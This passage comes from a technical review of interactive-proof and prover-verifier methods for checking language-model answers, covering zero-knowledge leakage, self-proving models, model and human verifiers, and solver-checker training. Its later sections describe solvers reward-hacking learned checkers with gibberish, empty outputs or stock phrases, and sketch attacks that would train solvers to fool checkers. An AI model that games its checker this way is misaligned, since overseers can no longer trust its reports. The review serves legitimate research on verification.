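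The leakage is half the sum of the absolute differences between each conversation's real and simulated probabilities. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. If the simulator can only guess the reply about the dishonest verifier's graph, the leakage is 0.5.

Hammond and Adam-Day turn this definition into a game, zk-nip, by adding two players to nip. A second verifier questions the prover and tries to maximise the leakage, while a simulator tries to minimise it. Both receive the correct answer, so only additional information counts as leakage. The prover also tries to minimise leakage, but only after minimising its nip loss.

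That order of priority matters because a prover that always sends the same message leaks nothing, even though it also proves nothing. In one round of the graph protocol, the best prover has a nip loss of −0.5, and one that always names the first graph has a loss of 0. If the best prover leaks 0.5 and the game adds leakage to the loss with a weight above 1, the useless prover has the lower total loss.

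An approximate equilibrium in which the deciding verifier commits first and the prover second is a valid zero-knowledge proof system (Theorem 12). The theorem doesn't cover the converse. The usual definition of zero knowledge limits leakage only on true claims, but the game also counts leakage on false ones. A prover that leaks only when it lies can therefore satisfy the definition and still have a reason to change its strategy.

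The guarantee is also limited by the lowest leakage possible under the game's stricter measure, which is the largest leak over all inputs. If the prover's best lie about some false claim must leak 0.3, the prover gains nothing by leaking less than 0.3 on true claims. Leakage is also difficult to measure in training, because the figure can be too low if the second verifier is bad at extracting information, or too high if the simulator is bad at imitation.

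Hammond and Adam-Day's main practical motive is to stop people from copying a model by querying it. They also expect AI systems to consult one another, and a system might pick up private information or dangerous capabilities in the process. Zero knowledge offers only partial protection against copying, because the verifier still receives the answer. Anyone who collects enough questions and answers can train a model on them, even if the proofs reveal nothing about how the prover reached its answers.

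## Verifiers fixed in advance: algorithms, ready-made models and people

Training a verifier leaves its soundness uncertain, because a better attack than those tried might still fool it. Researchers can instead choose a verifier in advance and leave it unchanged. It can be an algorithm with a proven soundness error, a ready-made language model whose error rate they measure, or a person, whose reliability is a necessary assumption in the existing theory.

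### Models that prove their answers to an algorithm

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train only the prover. Their "Self-Proving model" answers a question and then tries to convince a fixed algorithm that the answer is right. The work appeared at the NeurIPS conference under a new title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), which refers to two separate quantities:

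- **Soundness error**, s, is a worst case over all inputs and provers.
- **Verifiability** is an average. It is the probability β that the model gets its answer accepted on an input drawn from a given distribution.

The first depends only on the verifier, and the second depends on the model. Together they imply that the model is correct on at least β − s of the inputs. If β is 0.6 and s is 0, a user who relies only on accepted answers never gets a wrong one, however unusual the input. But on 40% of inputs the user gets no accepted answer, even though some of the rejected answers may be right.

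The experiments use greatest common divisors. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and sends the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.
2. 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

The first check shows that no common divisor is larger than 53, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53. The second shows that 53 is itself a common divisor. Suitable multipliers, called Bézout coefficients, exist for every pair of positive whole numbers, so the completeness error is zero. The two checks rule out every false claim in the same way, so the soundness error is also zero.

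A false claim can pass one of the two checks, but not both. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but no multiples of them add up to 1, because every such sum is a multiple of 53. The number 106 equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it doesn't divide 159.

This verifier could compute the answer without the prover. Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 in fewer than 20 divisions. The experiments use this task to test whether a network can learn to prove its answers.

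### Learning from accepted proofs

In Transcript Learning, the developer collects conversations that the verifier accepted and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side. Amit and colleagues analyse this method using the agreement A, the probability that the model's messages exactly match those in an accepted conversation when the verifier asks the same questions. A match guarantees acceptance, so verifiability is at least A.

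If α<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token of the prover's side, each update moves the weights in the direction

(α<sub>1</sub> × α<sub>2</sub> × …) × (∇ln α<sub>1</sub> + ∇ln α<sub>2</sub> + …).

The average of these updates is the gradient of A. The convergence theorem states that the expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε after

N ≥ 4C²B²L² / ε²

samples. Here C is the number of tokens in the proof system's messages, B limits the size of the weights that solve the task, and L limits how fast the log-probabilities change with the weights. Doubling C or halving ε quadruples the number of samples, so short proofs help.

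The theorem assumes that some weights within the limit B reach an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, and that A is concave in the weights, meaning that its rate of increase never grows along any straight line. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity doesn't hold for deep networks in general.

As stated, the assumption is even more restrictive, because if the weights can take any values, A can be concave only if it is constant. A concave function that increases in one direction must fall without limit in the opposite direction, but A is a probability and can't fall below zero. The proof still works if A is concave within distance B of the starting point and training moves the weights back whenever they leave that region.

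Even the repaired assumption describes a network poorly. In the experiments' format, the answer 53 and its proof take nine tokens. A model that chose evenly among about 210 tokens would produce them with probability about 10<sup>−21</sup>. Concavity would require agreement to reach nearly half its final value midway along the straight line from that model to the solution.

Agreement can also understate how well a model proves its answers. For example, 53 can be written as 212 − 159 or as 3 × 159 − 2 × 212. If half the training conversations used each proof, no model could match a randomly chosen conversation more than half the time, even if the verifier accepted all of the model's proofs. The theorem therefore requires training conversations that nearly always use the same proof for a given input.

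Collecting the conversations is easy if an efficient honest prover exists, since the developer can run it. Otherwise the developer may be able to start with a proof and construct an input that it fits. For example, factoring p − 1 is hard for a large prime p, but a developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and keep the result as p if it is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns that come from the construction process and don't carry over to other inputs.

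### Working steps and rewards from the verifier

The annotated version of Transcript Learning lets the model write some of its working before the proof. For 46 and 39, the proof is −11 and 13, because 13 × 39 − 11 × 46 = 1. Euclid's algorithm finds these coefficients through the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1. The model learns to write out the first few steps, and a simple program removes them before the verifier reads the proof.

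The third method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, doesn't need any accepted conversations. The model writes an answer and a proof, and the developer runs the verifier on them. If the verifier accepts, the update makes that output more likely; otherwise the weights stay the same. The average update follows the gradient of verifiability. But the model can't learn if the verifier never accepts its output, so it first needs some Transcript Learning. Amit and colleagues leave a convergence theorem for this method to future work.

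Anil and colleagues used similar training to attack frozen verifiers, but their prover could gain by finding a false proof. No false proof exists here, so the prover can improve only by giving more correct answers with valid proofs.

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The latest version of their paper gives these results:

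| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the right answer but failed to prove it for 38.5% of the pairs. Annotation eliminated most of these cases. At every limit on the number of written steps, the models proved answers for more pairs than Euclid's algorithm finishes within that limit, so they did more than copy the algorithm's steps.

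The run in the third row started from a weaker model than the one that proved 60.3%, so it doesn't continue from the second row. In the text, verifier feedback raises verifiability from 40% to 79.3%, but the caption of the learning curve gives a starting point of 48%. The feedback run took a month and four days on one GPU, compared with about 75 minutes for each annotated run.

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, far less than the legibility tax in OpenAI's game, though the task was much simpler. The main limitation, as Hammond and Adam-Day point out, is that someone has to design the verifier. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to approximate answers, where the verifier must accept a perfect answer and reject any whose error exceeds a threshold. That still requires an exact measure of error. Their current method also needs a separate model for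 each task.

### Ready-made models that can withhold an answer

No known algorithm can check the answers to most expert questions. For these, *Trust but Verify* uses pairs of ready-made language models to decide which of the prover's answers a system should report and which it should withhold. The procedure, called prover-verifier deliberation, works like this:

1. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five subclaims and a short argument.
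2. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the subclaim it finds least convincing.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the subclaim or changes its answer, and the verifier judges again. The verifier gets at most 12 turns.

The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. The main measure of success is the accuracy of the reported answers, but this depends heavily on how often the prover is right, so it is a weak measure of soundness. For a more direct measure, the last two columns show how many correct and wrong answers the system reports, calculated from the published figures.

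| Questions | Prover and verifier | Accuracy of reported answers | Correct answers reported | Wrong answers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | The same, with at least one challenge | 90% | 73% | 33% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 98% | 54% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97% | 58% | 27% |
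| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 69% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 67% | 39% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the first row, Sonnet gave 46 wrong answers and Haiku let 24 of them through. Requiring at least one challenge reduced this to 13 of 40. GPT-5.4-mini let through only 2 of 44 wrong answers, but it blocked nearly half of the correct ones.

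On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku was more likely to approve a wrong answer than a correct one. Its average completeness and soundness errors add up to about 1.1, which is worse than ignoring the prover. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to Haiku challenging claims it partly recognised and accepting those it couldn't evaluate. Stronger models did better overall, but on the 25 engineering questions, the answers that GPT-5.5 and Gemini reported were also less accurate than those they withheld.

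Haiku looked much harder to fool in the deception test from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where it accepted only 6.1% of the wrong answers assigned to Sonnet. This is likely because the test covered all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could probably answer itself, whereas Sonnet's own mistakes tend to be plausible answers to hard questions. A low acceptance rate for assigned wrong answers is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from a model's own mistakes.

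A simpler method had Sonnet answer each GPQA question eight times and reported only unanimous answers. It reported answers to 72% of questions, with 91.5% accuracy. Deliberation with a compulsory challenge reported answers to 65%, with 89.9% accuracy, using about six model calls instead of eight. The two methods miss different errors. On the 54% of questions where both approved the answer, accuracy was 96.3%, so a second model's challenges seem to add information.

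Measuring the gap in accuracy between reported and withheld answers requires knowing the correct answers, although *Trust but Verify* presents a shrinking gap as a warning sign that works without them. The share of answers reported can be measured without the correct answers, but it can mislead. Opus and Sonnet, whose verdicts were nearly uninformative, reported 67% of their answers on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 52% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. A user would need labelled questions similar to the new ones to know whether to trust the verifier.

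The measured rates also depend on the prover defending its honest best answer. The paper says that the procedure has no formal soundness guarantee and that a strategic prover could defeat it.

### When a person can be the verifier

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces the verifier model with a person who can make mistakes. In its main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions don't overlap". In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant records and compares them with the originals.

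If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correct check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, here 1 − 1/J, and let h be the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − h(1 − q).

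The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. The organiser divides the score by q̄ after each passed check and rejects the claim if any check fails. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if the allotted rounds run out first.

For a false claim, the expected score never increases from one round to the next. It starts at 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound is the soundness theorem, and it holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

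A true claim is always accepted if the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round needed to reach the threshold. With K rounds, the probability of acceptance is therefore at least (ah)<sup>K</sup>, where a is the lowest probability of an adequate answer. More rounds make false acceptance less likely but give a true claim more chances to fail. In one of the paper's examples, which limits false acceptance to 10% and false rejection to 20%, reviews of 2 to 11 rounds meet both limits.

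The method works poorly for the schedule. With 100 requirements, h at 0.98 and δ at 0.05, the organiser needs 305 passed checks, though checking every requirement once takes only 100. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed probability of accepting a conflict-free schedule is about 0.2%. The paper also reports a scheduling review that needs more checks than its budget allows.

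Random checks are much more useful when each one is likely to expose an error. To check a claimed matrix product AB = C, Freivalds' method picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This avoids multiplying the two matrices, and a wrong product passes with probability at most one half. The paper compares five such checks with a single direct multiplication that uses the same total effort:

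| Review | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five checks meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. This result depends on assumptions about how much mental effort each task takes. Halving the assumed effort for direct multiplication changes its figures to 3.4% and 96.6%, which is better than the five checks on the second measure and nearly as good on the first.

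A reviewer will often want to follow up on a suspicious answer instead of drawing another requirement at random. The theorem allows this, but follow-ups add nothing to the guaranteed probability of exposing an error unless someone can put a lower bound on their chance of exposing one. If the organiser draws a random requirement in only half the rounds and has no such bound for the follow-ups, the guaranteed probability falls from 1/J to 1/(2J).

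### An assumption about human error

The value of h has to hold after every possible conversation, including one designed to confuse the reviewer. The main weakness of the human version is that it assumes a limit on how far the model can mislead a person about the result of a check. This assumption might hold when the reviewer compares two times with an official record, but it might not when the reviewer judges whether a step in a long legal or scientific argument is valid.

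The experiments used a second language model as the verifier instead of people, so they don't provide an estimate of h. Earlier research cited in the paper gives reason for caution. In a 2020 experiment, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Their judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. In a 2024 fact-checking study, explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. OpenAI's raters became less accurate when training changed how the model wrote, so an error rate measured with one model may not apply to the next.

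In the proofs of Chen and colleagues, human judgements define the right answer and an algorithm is the verifier. Here the claim is true or false whatever the reviewer decides, and the reviewer may be wrong.

### Changing the prover or the task

If a developer replaces the prover with a more capable model, the divisor algorithm needs no new test, because its soundness proof covers every prover. If the verifier is a language model, the developer has to measure the error rates again, since the new prover will make different mistakes and may give more convincing arguments for them. With the human reviewer, q stays the same because it comes from the random draw, but h may fall if the new model is better at making a false comparison look right.

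The verifiers rank in roughly the opposite order by the range of claims they can handle. A language model can read a program and question its author about whether the program meets a loosely worded request. The human protocol needs checks with a known chance of exposing any error, which inspecting random lines of a program doesn't provide. The algorithm needs an exact definition of a correct program.

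## Training a solver and a checker together without an adversary

Since 2025, several groups have trained a problem-solving language model alongside a learned checker, which usually keeps learning as the solver improves. These systems resemble prover-verifier games, except that no model earns a reward for getting a false solution accepted. "Solver" and "checker" describe the models better than "prover" and "verifier" because the checker is often as large as the solver, or the same model, and nobody trusts it from the outset.

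### Three training schemes

*RL Tango* (2025) trains two 7-billion-parameter models on maths problems with known answers. The solver writes a solution in steps, and the checker marks each step correct or incorrect before giving a verdict on the whole solution. The checker earns its main reward when its verdict is right according to the known answer, so nobody has to label individual steps. The checker is updated once for every three updates to the solver.

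The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a solution with K steps, it also gets 1/K for each step the checker approves and −1/K for each step the checker doesn't. The weight on these step rewards starts at 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the learning algorithm, and decays to 0.001. The decay is meant partly to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

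After 200 updates, the solver trained with a checker averaged 46.1% accuracy on five sets of maths problems, compared with 37.0% for a solver trained on final answers alone. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, accuracy doubled from 10% to 20%, or three more problems. Both solvers had the same number of updates, but this comparison doesn't count the computation used for the checker. In a smaller experiment with an easy word task, a solver paired with a frozen checker was less accurate than one with no checker.

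Many proofs have no final answer to compare with a key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a checker for such proofs. It describes a proof's flaws and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the checker's reward falls as its score moves away from theirs. Since a checker could give the right score but invent the flaws, Shao and colleagues also trained a "meta-verifier" on experts' ratings of the critiques, and multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The critiques' average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, though the ratings came from the meta-verifier itself.

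The checker's score is then the solver's main reward. With a long search that ran up to 64 checks on each proof, the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition, as judged by mathematicians. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but that is weaker evidence because the system's own final checker did the grading.

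*V<sub>1</sub>* (2026) trains one 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to score them in pairs. The solver is rewarded only when its program passes all its tests, so the checker's scores don't affect the solver's reward. With the same number of sampled outputs per problem, the model's programs were correct 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than when it was trained only to write them.

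| | *RL Tango* | *DeepSeekMath-V2* | *V<sub>1</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's output | A mark for each step and a verdict | A critique and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 | Scores for two programs |
| Checker's labels | Known final answers | Experts' scores, later automated labels | Test results |
| Solver's reward | Final answer, plus step marks with a falling weight | Checker's score, plus a reward for accurate self-assessment | Test results |
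| When the checker learns | After every three solver updates | Between rounds of solver training | At every training step |

Better solving is weak evidence that the checker is sound, because practice at checking can improve a solver even if the resulting checker is easy to fool. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for checking its own work became about as good at solving as one trained to solve.

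### When a mistake by the checker pays

A sneaky prover gets no reward for a correct solution, so it has to search for convincing false ones even on problems it could easily solve. The solver in *DeepSeekMath-V2* gets the same reward for a flawed proof that the checker accepts as for a sound one, so training reinforces whichever kind it produces.

Training compares attempts at the same problem. On an easy problem, nearly every attempt is sound and gets full reward, so training has nothing to reinforce and a weakness in the checker can go unnoticed. On a problem too hard for the solver, a flawed proof that the checker accepts may be the only attempt that gets any reward. From then on, the solver has much the same incentive as a sneaky prover.

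Shao and colleagues try to counter this by having the solver assess its own proof. In the solver's reward, the checker's score for the proof has a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment 0.24. The self-assessment part depends on how closely the solver's own score matches the checker's and on the quality of the written assessment. If the written assessment gets full marks, the rewards for a proof with a fatal flaw are as follows.

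| Checker's score | Solver's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flaw found) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (flaw found) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (flaw missed) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 (flaw missed) | 1 | 1 |

The solver gains by admitting a flaw that the checker finds but loses by admitting one that the checker misses, so the rule encourages honesty only about flaws the checker can find.

In *RL Tango*, a wrong final answer always lowers the solver's reward, and misleading the checker about the steps raises it less as the steps' weight in that reward falls. But, as in OpenAI's game, a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step still counts as correct. The checker can also get its reward by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without finding the faulty step.

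The solver in *V<sub>1</sub>* is not rewarded for fooling the checker, but it can learn to make the checker's task too easy. When training included pairs of two wrong programs, the model could collapse into writing empty programs, which it could then easily mark as wrong. *V<sub>1</sub>* therefore trains the checker only on pairs with at least one correct program. The checker could also collapse into giving every program a middling score, so it earns a reward only for scores within 0.2 of the correct value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

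These failures resemble those of the verifiers trained collaboratively in 2021, which failed under both attacks. The newer checkers are at least trained on many wrong solutions, but none of those solutions were produced to fool the checker.

### Ordinary solvers that fooled their checkers

In several experiments, solvers exploited a learned checker without any instruction to deceive. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a solver trained against a fine-tuned checker learned to get the checker's approval with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects similar cases. One judge accepted the opening words of an argument so readily that 94% of the solver's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

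In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent that had to complete tasks with software tools put increasingly complex code into its outputs until the language model judging them made mistakes. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

Most of these exploits are so crude that a person would spot them at once. They show that reinforcement learning can find a checker's mistakes without a sneaky role, but they give little evidence about whether it would also find subtle false proofs like those in the later rounds of OpenAI's game. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a mistake matters only if the solver can reach the output that triggers it. An ordinary solver may stumble on an empty answer early but may never produce a carefully disguised false lemma by chance.

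A better checker makes this kind of failure less likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained solvers against two judges, one that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements and one that agreed on 92%. The solver with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the other was still improving at the end of training.

### Keeping the checker up to date

A frozen checker also becomes less accurate as the solver changes. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that a frozen checker made more errors as the solver improved, while one that kept learning made fewer. *V<sub>1</sub>* did better when the checker trained on the solver's current programs than when it trained on ones collected beforehand. Both results cover only the solutions the solver happens to produce, which is a narrower test than searching for the checker's worst mistakes.

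The updates need new labels, and labelling proofs takes a lot of work. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling in the last two rounds of training. The checker analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to experts.

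Repeating the analysis helps with flaws that the checker sometimes catches. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is less than 4%. But if the checker never finds a certain kind of flaw, the procedure labels proofs with only that kind of flaw as complete and trains the next checker to accept them. Shao and colleagues say the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no error rate.

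Other systems rely even less on outside labels. *CoVerRL* (2026) builds its training labels from the solver's majority and minority answers, and uses the checker to filter out answers on which the solver is consistently wrong. On one small model, more than 90% of the rewards were accurate. *Sci-CoE* (2026) starts with a few labelled problems, then trains the solver and checker together without labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a solver and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Labels that depend on neither model would expose this. In a language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell, and audit-based corrections reversed the decline.

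### How often checkers accept wrong proofs

The most detailed error rates come from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the reward from *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs. The team used three versions of the model as checkers: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, and one fine-tuned on examples of both writing and checking them. They didn't train a checker jointly with the solver.

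They tested these checkers on 300 proofs. A panel accepts a proof only if enough of its separate judgements give full marks.

| Panel | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| The two trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
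| The two trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The original model has the lowest sum of the two error rates in the table, at 0.54, and the unanimous panel of 16 has the highest, at 0.82. Moshkov and colleagues still chose that panel for the 2026 IMO, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for a better one, while rejecting a correct proof only prolongs the search.

Even the strictest panel accepted two faulty proofs among its 25. One had only a minor gap, but the other claimed a result that a simple counterexample refutes. All three versions gave both proofs full marks in all of their eight judgements, so asking the same models again would not have helped.

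These rates depend on a jury of three outside language models that decided which proofs were correct. At the IMO, the panel and the jury each put the system's total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The difference came from two problems that both the panel and the jury scored too high. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found a larger gap on a set of hard proof problems, where an automated grader gave *DeepSeekMath-V2* an average score of 73.8, which was 11.9 points above the human rating.

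Sharing a model between solver and checker probably makes this worse. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), built on OpenAI's o3, made more errors on proofs written by o3 than on those by other models. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research-level proofs, also found that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the final solver both writes and checks proofs during the search, and each round's solver starts from the weights of that round's checker.

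*Theoria* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 95 arguments with planted flaws. When GPT-5.5 judged each argument as a whole, it missed 16 of the 95. It caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors but only 20 of 32 hidden premises. A method that checks each step separately caught 90 of the 95. GPT-5.5 was not trained as a checker, and nobody had optimised the flaws to get past it.

### Attacks still to be tried

Neither *DeepSeekMath-V2* nor the main text of *RL Tango* reports an attack on the finished checker. *RL Tango* argues that its checker is harder to exploit because it samples its judgements at random, but a solver can still learn what raises the average judgement. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) comes closer to an adversarial test. It automatically generates deceptive proofs, similar to those a sneaky prover would produce, and uses them to test and fine-tune graders.

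A frozen-verifier test would be fairly easy to run on *RL Tango*'s checker, because the answer key would identify solutions with wrong final answers. A new solver would earn a reward whenever the checker approved one of them. Errors are also easy to identify in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trains a solver against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scores every output.

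Proofs have no answer key, but an attacker could make a theorem false, for example by tightening a bound past a known counterexample. The attacker could then train a solver to prove the false version. Any proof the checker accepted would be a soundness failure, and no expert would have to read the proof to establish that.
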